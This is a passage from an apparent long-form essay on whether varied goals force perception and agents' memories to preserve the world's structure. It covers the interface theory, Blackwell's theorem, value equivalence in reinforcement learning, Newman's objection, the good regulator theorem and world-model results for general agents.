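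So most of the advantage in that comparison comes from flexible action. Berke and colleagues' simulations are a fairer test in this respect, because every agent, whatever its percepts, recalculates what each colour is worth under the current payoff.

Angelucci, Fano and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary Dynamics and Accurate Perception*, base their argument on changes in the environment. They imagine sparrows feeding on worms that evolve to be smaller. A sparrow whose perception was tuned to how much food a given number of worms used to provide would keep treating that number as enough. One that perceived the worms more accurately could move to a place with more or bigger ones.

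Their mathematical model is weaker than the example. Two features of the environment, x and y, rise and fall over time, and their usefulness to the organism is

U = x + y − xy/I,

where I is a constant. The realist organism estimates U as x + y, which is slightly wrong. The interface organism's estimate is exactly right at the start but never changes. If I is 10 and both features start at 1, the true value is 1.9, the realist's estimate is 2 and the interface organism's is 1.9. When both features have fallen to 0.5, the true value is 0.975. The realist now estimates 1, while the interface organism still estimates 1.9.

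Angelucci and colleagues say that the realist is closer to the truth at all times after the start, but this cannot be right for the first moments, when the interface organism's error has only begun to grow from zero. A more serious problem is that the formula for U never changes, so a percept tuned to usefulness would respond to x and y through that formula and always be correct. The model's losing organism has a percept that doesn't respond to its surroundings at all, which is not what the interface theory proposes.

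A second model asks how many of N relevant features an organism should keep track of when information is costly. If f is the number of harmful changes in the environment, w the average harm that each one does, and c the basic cost of information, the best number is

K = N(1 − √(c / (f w))).

When c and w are equal, an organism facing four harmful changes should track half of the features, and one facing a hundred should track 90% of them. An organism in an unstable environment therefore has a clear reason to gather more information. But this result concerns how much an organism knows, not whether its percepts preserve the world's structure. Angelucci and colleagues describe their model as only a sketch.

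### The interface theory after the simulations

Work on the interface theory since 2022 still relies on the general argument about payoffs. *Fusions of Consciousness* (2023) rejects the idea that perceiving the truth must make an organism fitter. *Interfacing consciousness* (2024) uses the same argument to conclude that the symmetries people see almost certainly have zero probability of existing independently of them.

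The simulations by Berke and colleagues matter most for the step from payoffs to percepts. The researchers excluded every payoff function that only rose or only fell, so none of the 2,000 they used preserved the order of the resources. Yet the single perceptual map that served all these functions preserved that order in 97% of runs. Percepts therefore don't necessarily scramble the order of resources, even when every payoff function does.

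Berke and colleagues accept that selection acts only on payoff and that, in this sense, the winning percepts are still interfaces. Hoffman and Singh define interface strategies broadly enough to include those that preserve structure. The remaining disagreement is about which interfaces selection produces when there are many payoffs. A defender of the interface theory could still argue that an animal's payoffs do not vary smoothly along any common dimension, or that its percepts change with its goals.

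## Which distinctions a set of goals demands

One can work out exactly how much a set of goals requires of a representation, without simulating evolution, by finding which states of the world are worth the same under each goal. Suppose pools have eleven levels of salinity, from 1 (the freshest) to 11 (the saltiest), with the peaked payoffs from the earlier example: 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0. Levels 1 and 11 are worth the same, as are 2 and 10, 3 and 9, 4 and 8, and 5 and 7, while no other level matches level 6. A frog with this goal alone needs six percepts, one for each group. With fewer, two pools of different value would look the same, and the frog would have to guess whenever those were its only options.

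If the frog also has a second goal, under which the payoff falls from 20 at level 1 to 0 at level 11, it needs eleven percepts, because no two levels have the same value under that goal.

### Combining the groupings

The general rule needs only a little notation. Let φ be the map from states to percepts and f_g the payoff function for goal g. The representation loses nothing for a set of goals if, for every goal g in the set,

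φ(w) = φ(w′) implies f_g(w) = f_g(w′).

A partition divides states into non-overlapping groups. The combined partition puts two states in the same group only if they have the same payoff under every goal. A representation loses no information about these payoffs exactly when it keeps apart all the states that the combined partition separates. The third premise of the argument from flexible goals, that the goals depend on enough of the world's structure, then means precisely that the combined partition must separate every pair of states that the agent supposedly has to tell apart.

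Adding a goal does not always add distinctions. The falling payoff separates all eleven levels by itself, so the peaked one adds nothing to it. But two coarse goals can together separate all eleven levels even though neither does so alone. Suppose the frog has the peaked payoff and a second goal of finding larvae that live only at levels 1 to 5, in equal numbers at each. The second goal sorts the levels into only two groups, but it splits every pair that the peaked payoff leaves together, so the frog again needs eleven percepts.

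An agent that only has to accept or reject a pool needs fewer distinctions. If the frog lays its eggs wherever the peaked payoff is at least 10 and feeds wherever the falling payoff is at least 10, it lays at levels 3 to 9 and feeds at levels 1 to 6. It then needs only four percepts, one each for levels 1–2, 3–6, 7–9 and 10–11. In general, k yes-or-no goals divide the levels into at most 2ᵏ groups, so separating all eleven levels takes at least four such goals, or at least ten if each goal has a single cut-off.

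When pools are grouped by best action, a pool where laying and leaving are equally good can share a percept with pools where laying is best or with pools where leaving is best. There may therefore be several equally coarse representations that still let the agent choose a best action in every pool.

Requiring an agent to lose nothing is a strict standard. In the earlier example, an agent with four colours assigned in order earned 17.6 under the peaked payoff and 19 under the falling one. With eleven percepts and every level available, it would earn 20 under both, so the seven extra percepts add 2.4 and 1 respectively. If percepts use many resources, a good agent may do without the extra ones.

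### Noisy signals and Blackwell's theorem

So far, each state has produced one percept with certainty. Real senses are noisy, and the same pool may look different on different days. A noisy signal is a rule that gives the probability of each report in each state of the world. Signal B is a garbling of signal A if someone could produce B's reports from A's by adding noise or merging values, without looking at the world again. The statistician David Blackwell (1951) proved in *Comparison of Experiments* that A is at least as useful as B in every decision problem exactly when B is a garbling of A, a result known as Blackwell's theorem.

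Suppose a frog finds a pool that is equally likely to be fresh or briny, and one sensor identifies it correctly 90% of the time. A second sensor takes the first one's report and reverses it at random a quarter of the time, so it is right with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. The frog gains 1 if it drinks fresh water, loses 3 if it drinks brine, and gets 0 if it walks away. When the first sensor reports "fresh", drinking is worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 on average. That happens for half of all pools, so the sensor is worth 0.3 per pool. When the second sensor reports "fresh", drinking is worth 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the frog should never drink and the sensor is useless to it.

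Other payoffs would change these numbers, but none could make the second sensor better. As *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) explains, anyone with the better signal can add the noise and then do whatever they would have done with the worse one.

The converse is harder to prove. Suppose B is not a garbling of A. Then some pattern of behaviour, meaning the probability of each action in each state, is possible with B but not with A. The patterns possible with A form a convex set, which has no dents or holes, so a flat surface can separate that set from the pattern that only B allows. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) uses the numbers that define this surface, one for each combination of state and action, as payoffs under which B is better than A.

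Many pairs of signals are not ranked. For example, a cautious sensor might always recognise brine but mistake half of the fresh pools for brine, while a lenient one might always recognise fresh water but mistake half of the briny pools for fresh. Neither is a garbling of the other. The table shows each sensor's value per pool under two sets of payoffs, with fresh and briny pools still equally common.

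| Payoff from drinking | Cautious sensor | Lenient sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh +1, brine −10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Fresh +10, brine −1 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

Both sensors carry the same amount of information by the usual statistical measure. Which is better depends on whether brine or thirst is more dangerous to the frog, and a frog whose needs vary would benefit from a signal at least as good as both sensors.

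For noise-free percepts, the combined partition is the least detailed representation with that property. Bertschinger and Rauh (2014), in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*, prove that noisy signals do not always have an equivalent. Many signals may be at least as good as both originals, with no least informative one among them.

The phrase "every decision problem" allows the available actions and the agent's prior beliefs to vary as well as its payoffs, but the argument from flexible goals needs only the payoffs to vary. *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* shows that the theorem still holds when the actions and the prior are fixed, so it applies to one animal in one environment that wants different things at different times. The requirement can be weaker when the agent has few options. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) introduced a weaker comparison for problems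 with a limited number of possible decisions.

The theorem is far from showing that a real animal must see the world in full detail. The theorem's set of goals includes any table of payoffs one can write down, even one that rewards only a single distinction no animal has ever needed. For an actual set of goals, one has to check which distinctions it rewards.

### Models that are right about value

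The same reasoning applies to models of what happens next. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act from rewards, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a value function gives the total reward to expect from each state, with later rewards counting for less. Planning programs often compute values by repeatedly applying an update known as a Bellman operator,

T[v](s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)],

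where v is the current estimate of the values, A the action that the policy chooses in state s, r the reward, S′ the next state, and γ a number below 1 that discounts the future.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) calls two models value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions v if both models produce the same updates for every policy and function in those sets. Suppose that jumping left always takes a frog to a middling pool, and that fresh, middling and briny pools have values of 10, 5 and 0. A model that predicts a coin toss between fresh water and brine gives the jump the correct expected value, 5, so it is value equivalent to the truth even though its prediction is never right. Now add a second function that gives middling water a value of 10 and the other two 0. The jump's true expected value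 under this function is 10, but the wrong model gives 0. Only a model with the correct probabilities matches the truth under both functions.

Grimm and colleagues prove that the class of adequate models can only shrink as the set grows, and that the true model alone remains once the set includes all policies and all functions. They also give a bound on how fast it shrinks. With |S| states, |A| actions, m independent policies and k independent functions, and with the rewards already known, the dimension of the remaining class is at most

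|S| (|S||A| − mk).

With eleven states and three actions, the transition function has 330 free numbers before any restriction. The bound is 11 × (33 − 15) = 198 with three policies and five functions, and 0 with three policies and eleven functions. A function that is a weighted sum of functions already in the set adds no constraint, so a hundred goals whose value functions are all weighted sums of the same three functions constrain the model no more than those three do.

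This work aimed to justify leaving things out of a model. In experiments on small control tasks, Grimm and colleagues limited the capacity of the learned models and found that value-equivalent training led to better policies than ordinary training to predict the next state, especially when capacity was tightest. They interpret MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, as an application of the same principle. More recently, *VPFlow* (2026), a method for learning to reach goals from recorded data, treats states as equivalent for a goal when its value function assigns them the same value, just as the frog's peaked payoff groups levels 3 and 9.

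The follow-up paper *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason to vary the goals as well as the behaviour. It considers only the true value functions of policies under one reward. Many different models usually get the value of every possible policy right, and planning with any of them produces an optimal policy, so an agent with one fixed reward doesn't need to choose the true model.

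Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, ask when an agent's value estimates determine the transition function. In a maze where the only reward is at the exit, squares equally far from the exit have the same value, so the value of a move doesn't reveal which of them it leads to. But if actions have certain outcomes and the number of states is finite, almost any single reward function gives every possible next state a different value, so the value estimates do determine the transition function. The falling payoff separated the eleven salinity levels for the same reason.

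Chance makes the problem harder, because a mixture of outcomes can have the same average value as a single certain outcome, as in the coin-toss example. Letcher and colleagues prove that a set with as many goals as states is generally enough to determine the transition function. If each action can lead to at most N states, and those states are known, N − 1 goals typically suffice. Varying the behaviour is not a general substitute for varying the goals. In some environments with four or more states, the values of every policy at every discount factor still don't determine the transition function if they all come from a single reward.

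### Features that no goal depends on

The combined partition ignores any feature that no goal depends on, such as the colour of a pool's pebbles if it affects neither eggs nor larvae. *Proper Value Equivalence* shows that a model can likewise give a feature arbitrary dynamics and still support perfect planning if no policy's value depends on that feature. For example, the model could have the pebbles change colour every time the frog jumps.

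But a goal can depend on a feature that its description doesn't mention. Letcher and colleagues trained a simulated two-jointed arm to reach four targets, all defined by the position of its fingertip, then searched for the model that best fitted the arm's value estimates. The resulting model predicted the arm's motion accurately, and a policy trained entirely inside it was nearly optimal at reaching a specified velocity, even though no training goal involved velocity. This makes sense because the arm's velocity affects where its fingertip will be next, so the value estimates depend on velocity but would not depend on the arm's colour.

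The experiment shows that value estimates can contain information about the dynamics, but not that the arm's controller used that information to plan. The paper's theory also doesn't cover the experiment, because it guarantees a unique model only with far more than four targets of this kind.

### Relabelling

All of these results have the same weakness as support for accurate perception. If a representation loses no information, no relabelling of it does either. In Blackwell's terms, each version is a garbling of the other, so they are equally useful for every purpose. There are 11!, or 39,916,800, ways to assign eleven percepts to eleven salinities. If the percepts have an order, one assignment follows the order of salinity, one reverses it, and the other 39,916,798 scramble it. All of them meet the requirement to lose no information, so that requirement does not favour the first two.

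A world model has the same freedom if the names of its states don't matter. Letcher and colleagues cite an earlier result that optimal values determine a deterministic environment only up to isomorphism, that is, up to a consistent renaming of its states. Their own method recovers more because they give it the state variables and the reward for each state.

Varied goals therefore guarantee that percepts carry information, but guaranteeing that they preserve order and distance takes further assumptions. One is that the agent has few percepts and its payoffs are smooth. If no payoff changes by more than L between neighbouring levels, an agent that merges levels at most d steps apart loses at most L × d in any single choice. With the two payoffs from the earlier example, the largest step is 8, so the agent never loses more than 8 by merging two neighbours, but it can lose 20 by merging levels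 1 and 11. This is why the simulations by Berke and colleagues produced unbroken runs of colour. However, this assumption determines only which levels share a percept, not the order of the labels.

Ordered labels do make decoding simpler. Suppose salinity has 1,000 levels and each goal makes an unbroken range of them acceptable. A frog with scrambled percepts needs a table of 1,000 yes-or-no entries for each goal. If the percepts are in order, it needs only the two ends of the range. This advantage requires the frog to have some way to compare a percept with a limit. The percepts don't have to be evenly spaced, because the limits work just as well if they aren't. Agents that calculate payoffs as weighted sums of internal quantities face tighter constraints. Research on learning many tasks uses these constraints to recover shared structure.

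An agent that must generalise to new cases may need distances too. Suppose a frog has just acquired the goal with the falling payoff and has tried only levels 3 and 5, worth 16 and 12. If its percept of level 4 lies halfway between the other two, it can correctly estimate a payoff of 14. If level 4 looks closer to level 11 than to either of its neighbours, the frog has no reason to make that estimate and must try the pool to find out. This is probably the best practical argument for preserving structure, since people often take up goals they have little experience with. But the argument holds only if the new payoffs vary smoothly along the same dimension as the old ones, and if the agent learns in a way that treats similar percepts alike.

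### Newman's objection

The claim that a representation has "the same structure" as the world also needs care, because of an objection that the mathematician Max Newman made to the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that people can know the structure of the unperceived world but nothing else about it. Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that this would amount to knowing almost nothing.

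Newman starts from the standard definition, on which two systems have the same structure if one can pair their members so that a relation holds among members of the first exactly when a chosen relation holds among their partners in the second. His example is a map of acquaintances, with a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two people who know each other. The people and the dots share only this structure, but the map is informative because everyone knows what the lines stand for.

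Now suppose that nobody knows what relation the lines represent, and the claim is only that some relation among the people has this pattern. Any group of the right size satisfies this claim, because any list of pairs counts as a relation in the mathematical sense. If the map is a square, for example, one can seat four people around a table in any order and let the relation be "sits next to". So from the claim that the world has a certain structure under some unspecified relation, we learn only how many things there are.

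Newman argues that counting only real relations, and not arbitrary lists, doesn't help. Once the objects have names, it is easy to find relations that are real but trivial, such as having names from different alphabets. Requiring the relation to be important doesn't help either, since nobody can judge the importance of a relation they know nothing else about.

Philosophers still dispute how much damage this does to Russell's view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* describes several replies, including proposals to count only natural or causally significant relations. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, argues that the triviality charge doesn't show that structural knowledge is uninformative. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* separates two readings of Russell. Knowing only that some suitable relations exist amounts to knowing how many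 things there are, but knowing which pattern the actual relations form is far from trivial.

In perception, then, one must specify the relations among percepts and the relations in the world before comparing them. Suppose a frog's eleven percepts are completely scrambled. We could still say they preserve the order of salinity by defining one percept as "lower" than another whenever a fresher pool causes it. Every frog that tells the eleven levels apart passes this test, so passing it shows only that the frog can tell them apart.

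A substantive test would rank the salinities with an instrument and rank the percepts by something independent of their causes, such as the firing rate of a nerve or the comparisons in the frog's own decision rule. If the eleven percepts were assigned at random, their order would then match the order of salinity, or its exact reverse, about once in 20 million tries.

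## Whether one representation must serve every goal

If hunger changed how pools looked to the frog, the frog would not need percepts that preserve the order of salinity. Berke and colleagues recognise that defenders of the interface theory could make this argument. For example, an apple might look one way to someone who wants to eat it and entirely different to someone who wants to throw it.

They reply that human perception seems to be cognitively impenetrable, meaning that beliefs and goals cannot change how the senses process signals, except by directing attention.

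### Whether goals change what people see

The usual evidence comes from illusions that persist even when the viewer knows about them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in arrowheads that point outwards on one line and inwards on the other, and one line looks longer. It still looks longer to someone who has just measured both. So a person's beliefs can fail to correct what they see. The illusion is weaker evidence about goals, since hunger might affect the frog's vision even if knowledge could not.

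Other researchers claim to have found direct effects of needs and desires on perception. Phillips and Firestone (2023) recount two well-known examples in *Visual adaptation and the purpose of perception*. Bhalla and Proffitt (1999) reported that slopes look steeper to people wearing a heavy backpack, which would discourage them from climbing beyond their strength. Balcetis and Dunning (2010) reported that desirable things, such as chocolate, look closer than undesirable ones. The backpack result became part of what Collier and Lawson (2018) call the action-specific account, which holds that people literally see the world scaled to their ability to act in it.

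Durgin, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Who Is Being Deceived?*, tested whether the weight of the backpack or the experimental situation produced the effect. Three groups judged the slope of a wooden ramp. The first carried nothing, and the second wore a heavy backpack without explanation. The third also wore a heavy backpack but was told it held equipment for monitoring their ankle muscles, and had electrodes attached to their ankles to make this convincing. The third group's estimates were no different from those of the group without a backpack. The highest estimates came from people in the second group who guessed the purpose of the backpack and thought it had affected them. Durgin and colleagues concluded that the backpack changed what people reported, not what they saw.

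The purpose of such an experiment is easy to guess. For *Demand Characteristics, Not Effort*, researchers gave 14 students a description of a similar experiment on judging distances. Nine correctly stated the hypothesis, and the other five expected an effect but didn't say in which direction.

Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl extended this criticism to the whole field in a 2016 review, *Cognition does not affect perception*. They argued that a few common errors could explain hundreds of reported effects. For example, researchers had mistaken changes in judgement or memory for changes in perception, or had overlooked simple visual differences between the things they showed people. They had also seldom checked that an effect disappears where the theory predicts it should. If wearing a backpack made all slopes look steeper, a board that people tilt to match a hill would look steeper too, and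 the two distortions would cancel out.

The review appeared with many commentaries that objected to it, and the dispute continues. Scholl also co-authored the simulations with many payoffs, so the cases for impenetrability and for veridical perception come partly from the same researcher. But the backpack experiment is strong evidence against that particular effect, whether or not the general claim is right.

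Attention is harder to dismiss, because if a hungry frog attends to a pool's colour and a frog ready to lay attends to its size, they are in effect working with different percepts. Philosophers disagree about whether this counts as goals altering perception. The argument from flexible goals doesn't depend on the answer, because selecting some features over others leaves things out but doesn't make fresh water and brine look alike while keeping both distinct from moderately salty water. A percept tuned to the needs of eggs would have to do that.

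Perceptual learning also changes how things look. In some experiments, people learn to divide a series of gradually blending faces into two groups at an arbitrary boundary. After training, they tend to judge faces in the same group as more alike than they did before. Dustin Stokes and Vincent Bergeron (2015) take such results as proof that learned categories alter perception, while critics reply that exposure to the faces could retrain the visual system without involving beliefs. Either way, the change requires training. That can explain why an expert sees differently from a novice, but it is too slow for a frog with two needs, which would have to switch between its percepts as soon as it stopped being hungry.

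Some theories of vision combine a fixed representation with a flexible one. Phillips and Firestone describe Xu's (2018) proposal that one visual system builds a detailed model of the world regardless of the perceiver's goals, while another represents only what matters for the current task. If this is right, people have a general representation as well as goal-specific ones.

Given this uncertainty, Berke and colleagues claim only that if perception is cognitively impenetrable, defenders of the interface theory cannot appeal to a different percept for each goal. Their argument against the theory requires both fixed perception and changing goals. A fixed perceptual system with one goal can be an interface, and so can each percept of an agent whose perception changes with its goals.

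### What an agent cannot recover

The psychologist Alan Gilchrist (2020) argues that perception should resist such influences for the same reason a country needs a free press. A distortion that serves one purpose spoils the information for every other purpose. For example, a hill that looks too steep may keep a tired walker from climbing it, but it may also mislead someone who later wants to use it as a landmark or climb it to escape a flood.

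This argument works against an agent that relies on memory, but not against one that can always look again, because the distortion could vanish along with the goal that produced it. Suppose hunger does change how pools look to a frog. In the morning, ready to lay, the frog visits six pools and remembers each one only as good or bad for eggs. By evening it is hungry and the pools are out of sight. The pools it remembers as bad include both brine and fresh water full of larvae, and its changed perception can't help it tell them apart. An agent loses any information it doesn't store before learning its goal, unless it can observe the same thing again. This holds whatever the psychology of perception turns out to be.

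### The good regulator theorem

A well-known theorem in control theory seems to imply that such an agent must store a model of its environment. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that controlling a system as well and as simply as possible requires a model of it. They concluded that a brain must build models of its environment as it learns, insofar as it is a successful and efficient regulator.

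In their set-up, a system is in some state S, a regulator takes an action R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. For a thermostat, these might be the weather, the heater setting and the temperature of the room. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

H(Z) = Σ p(z) log₂(1/p(z)).

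It is zero if the same outcome always occurs.

If a regulator sometimes responds to the same state with actions that lead to different outcomes, it could reduce the entropy of the outcomes by always choosing the action whose outcome is already more common overall. So every action the best regulator might take in a given state leads to the same outcome. If several actions lead to that outcome, choosing among them at random is an "unnecessary" complication, and the simplest regulator always takes the same one. Its action is then a function of the state, R = h(S), and Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

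*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) gives an example with three equally likely states. A regulator produces the same outcome in two of them, but tosses a coin in the third and gets a different outcome half the time. The common outcome has a probability of 5/6, and the entropy of the outcomes is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always chooses the action that produces the common outcome in the third state, the entropy falls to zero.

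The proof is sound, but the conclusion is much weaker than the title suggests. The proof assumes that the regulator's action can depend directly on the true state, so the regulator doesn't have to infer that state. The definition of a model also allows any function of the state, including a constant one. Suppose a tank fills to a different level each night depending on the rain, but stays empty if its drain is open. A regulator that never closes the drain achieves zero entropy, because the tank is always empty. Its action is a constant function of the rainfall, so by this definition it is a model of the rain.

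Such a regulator need not be good in the ordinary sense either. A commenter on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* imagines a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. Trying to keep them clean works only some of the time, so the outcome can be most predictable when the regulator does nothing. Another reader replies that "good" here means only keeping the outcome regular.

Even when h isn't constant, it groups states by the action they call for, which is nearly what an interface strategy does when it groups them by payoff. So the original theorem gives no reason to expect a representation to be accurate about anything beyond what to do next.

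### A repair with many games

John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, the essay that the comments discuss, changes both the problem and the meaning of "model". The regulator receives only some data X, from which it must infer the hidden state S. The posterior distribution P(S | X) gives the probability of each state given that data. If two sets of data lead to the same posterior, the regulator faces the same decision, so the simplest optimal regulator acts the same way in both cases. It behaves as though it calculated the posterior and then discarded the data, although it might do this with a fixed table of responses and no posterior inside it.

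Wentworth uses the two batches of data, X and Y, to show that the regulator must contain something equivalent to the posterior. The regulator observes X, stores a summary M and loses access to X. Y then determines the game, meaning how well each action does in each state, and the regulator chooses its action using only M and Y.

The regulator must play every game optimally and store as little as possible. If the set of games is rich enough, any two observations that lead to different posteriors call for different actions in at least one game, so the summary must distinguish between them. If two observations lead to the same posterior, no game requires the regulator to tell them apart, and doing so would waste storage. Therefore

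M(x) = M(x′) exactly when P(S | x) = P(S | x′).

Suppose a frog passes a pool that is either fresh or briny. It observes one of four combinations of smell and plant life, which make the probability of fresh water 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. It learns later whether it needs to drink or lay eggs. In the first game, drinking gains 1 if the water is fresh and loses 1 if it is briny, so the frog should drink if the probability of fresh water is above 0.5. If this were the only game, one bit of memory would be enough, because only the last observation requires a different action. In the second game, laying eggs gains 1 in fresh water and loses 3 in brine. Laying is worthwhile only if the probability is above 0.75, so the frog must also distinguish 0.9 from 0.6. To play both games, it needs three memory states, one for each distinct probability, because the two observations that give 0.6 can share a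 state.

Two games are enough here because there are only three posteriors to separate. With two hidden states and games that each have one break-even probability, separating k distinct posteriors requires at least k − 1 games. An agent that tolerates small losses can use a coarser memory, since confusing a posterior of 0.60 with one of 0.61 rarely reduces its payoff much.

The requirement to store as little as possible also matters, because without it the frog could memorise everything it saw and smelled and work out the implications later. That memory would serve every game equally well, but it would be a recording, which most people wouldn't call a model. The other assumptions are that the payoffs depend on the hidden state, not on the first data themselves, and that there is only one optimal way to play, which keeps the proof simple.

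Relabelling the frog's three memory states makes no difference, so 0.6 need not be stored "between" 0.2 and 0.9. The posterior also describes only S. If S is the salinity of a pool, the memory contains no information about what happens when the frog jumps. It contains beliefs about the transition function only if S includes the rules of the environment and the games depend on them.

One reader of the essay applies its theorem to neural networks, treating the training data as X, the weights as M and each new test input as Y. The network does have to act without looking at its training data again. But training does not guarantee optimal performance or minimal storage, so for real networks the theorem gives at most a reason to expect something like a posterior.

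### Models that an observer supplies

Many simple machines regulate something successfully with no apparent internal model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues prove a version of the theorem that also covers these cases in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025). Their agent need not see the whole environment, and it may regulate its surroundings or itself, as an animal regulates its body temperature.

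At each step, the agent acts according to its internal state, the environment changes and sends back a sensor reading, and the agent's state changes in response. An observer chooses which combinations of agent state and environment state count as good. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty set of good combinations is closed, meaning that once agent and environment are in the set, they never leave it. The observer can then attribute a belief to the agent in each internal state x:

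belief(x) = all environment states y for which (x, y) is in the closed set.

Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs defined this way always change as a reasoner's beliefs should. After each action and sensor reading, the new belief includes every state of the environment that remains possible given the old belief. It may also include other states, because the agent is allowed to forget.

For example, a thermostat may have to keep a room between 19 and 21 degrees. The room warms by one degree per step when the heating is on and cools by one when it is off. The thermostat turns the heating on at 19 and off at 21. If the room starts at 19 degrees with the heating on, its temperature cycles between these limits forever. The heating is on only at 19 or 20 and off only at 20 or 21, so an observer can say that the thermostat in its "on" state believes the temperature is 19 or 20.

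This belief is true but contains little information, and the rule for how temperatures change comes from the observer's description of the room. Virgo and colleagues stress that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent. Their theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state and therefore one unchanging belief. A detective, whose internal state changes with every clue, is at the other extreme. They conclude that every good regulator can be interpreted as having a model, but it may be trivial. Success at a single task therefore doesn't show that an agent keeps much information about its surroundings. Wentworth's stronger conclusion depends on the variety of games and the limit on memory.

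### What a generalist's memory must contain

The agent in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* must infer which environment it is in, as the delivery robot did at the junction that looked the same in two buildings. Yamin and colleagues contrast this with earlier results in which the agent receives a label for its task or environment. Without a label, anything the agent knows about the environment must be in its memory.

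Their first theorem also says how different the memories must be. Let ε be the most that the agent's total reward may fall short of the best possible in either building, ρ the minimum probability that a near-optimal agent reaches the junction, γᵗ the discount on rewards from that time on, and g the gap in value between right and wrong actions there. Let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two buildings give to any set of memory states. If the robot reaches the junction at the same time t in both buildings, then

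D ≥ 1 − 2ε / (ρ γᵗ g).

If the robot always reaches the junction, the discount is 0.9, the gap is 1 and the shortfall is 0.09, then D is at least 0.8. Someone who could read only the robot's memory could then tell two equally likely buildings apart at least 90% of the time.

One goal is enough for this result, since the robot may want the lift in both buildings. The memories differ because the surroundings vary. Variety in goals matters only for the second theorem, which concerns recovering the transition function. That theorem assumes a memory that already supports one-step predictions, so it is not surprising that someone can extract them. Wentworth's argument derives the contents of memory from optimal play, while the second theorem assumes much of that content.

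Yamin and colleagues tested their ideas in a small grid world. A corridor forks into an upper and a lower arm, with a goal at the end of each. The agent knows which goal to reach, but in half of the environments the controls for up and down are swapped, and the agent can discover this only by trying them. An agent that picks an arm at random and stays with it succeeds half of the time. The table gives average success rates over eight training runs.

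| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| Memory of the last three steps, including actions | 88% |
| Recurrent network that sees states only | 75% |
| Recurrent network that sees states and actions | 78% |
| No memory, but told which controls apply | 100% |

The agent without memory did worse than chance because it often stalled at the fork until time ran out. Its lack of memory explains why it couldn't beat 50%, but the further drop reflects how it learned. Training also seems to have limited the recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next. One that received the correct label still succeeded only 78% of the time.

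The researchers then tried to read the type of controls from each agent's internal state. For every agent they tested, accuracy was at chance when the agent first reached the fork, because nothing in the corridor reveals how the controls work. After an agent had tried an arm and come back, accuracy was 97% to 100% for agents with memory and 50% for the one without.

These results fit the idea behind the theorem better than its exact conditions. The theorem compares the agent with one that already knows the environment and goes straight to the right arm. At the first visit, no agent's memory can differ between the two environments, so no agent can come close enough to that standard for the theorem to apply. The differences appear on later visits, which a fully informed agent would never make.

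The second experiment used the agents' internal states to predict where each action at the fork would lead. Predictions from the recurrent network that saw only states were wrong 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common result. Predictions from the agent that remembered three steps were wrong 33% of the time, compared with 47% for guessing the most common result. This agent had the highest success rate of those that had to discover the controls, yet its memory improved predictions less than either recurrent network's did. An agent can apparently remember enough to act well without storing the dynamics in a form that is easy to extract.

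### When separate representations are enough

An agent can use a separate representation for each goal if it can observe the world again whenever its goal changes. A frog beside a pool could perceive it first as a place to lay eggs and then as a source of food. But its eyes, nose or skin would have to respond differently to fresh water and brine, since later processing cannot restore a distinction that the sense organs have lost. Some early stage of perception must therefore serve all the goals, even if each percept does not. That stage must preserve the distinctions the goals require, but it need not arrange them in any order.

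If the pool will be out of reach, the frog can still prepare for goals it knows about in advance. In an earlier example, it accepted pools at salinity levels 3 to 9 for eggs and 1 to 6 for feeding. It could remember two yes-or-no answers about each pool, one for each need. Together, the answers sort the pools into the same four groups as a single shared representation would, so keeping separate records loses nothing for these two goals.

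If the frog keeps a separate record for each goal, every new yes-or-no goal adds one bit per pool, while four bits are enough to store which of the eleven levels a pool has. From the fifth goal onwards, it takes less memory to store the level and work out the answers when they are needed. If the frog later acquires a goal for which level 1 is good and level 2 is bad, its two old answers won't distinguish pools at those levels, and it will have to check the pools again.

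## The theorem that general agents contain world models

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove that if an agent does well enough at a wide enough range of goals, anyone who can find out what it would do can work out an approximate transition function from its choices. In this sense the agent's choices contain a world model, whether or not its designers gave it one. This method uses only the agent's behaviour, whereas learning how the environment works from an agent's memory or value estimates requires looking inside the agent.

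### The environment and the goals

The environment has a finite number of states. The agent always knows which state it is in and has at least two actions to choose from. The probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the action, and these probabilities never change. The agent can reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions, which rules out irreversible mistakes, such as a frog getting eaten.

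A simple goal requires the agent to reach a state or take an action from an acceptable set, either now, at the next step, or eventually. The agent may have to achieve several simple goals in order, and the number of these sub-goals is the goal depth, n. If a sub-goal is due at the next step and the agent misses it, the whole sequence fails.

A goal can also include alternatives. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that must either repair a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The repair requires a fixed series of actions, each of which must have the right result. The depth of such a goal is the depth of its longest alternative.

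The paper suggests that the robot has to weigh the difficulty of the repair against the chance of finding an engineer. Under the theorem's assumptions, however, the robot can always find one if it keeps looking, because "eventually" sets no time limit and no mistake is irreversible. The only real risk comes from sub-goals due at the next step, and the proof uses this fact.

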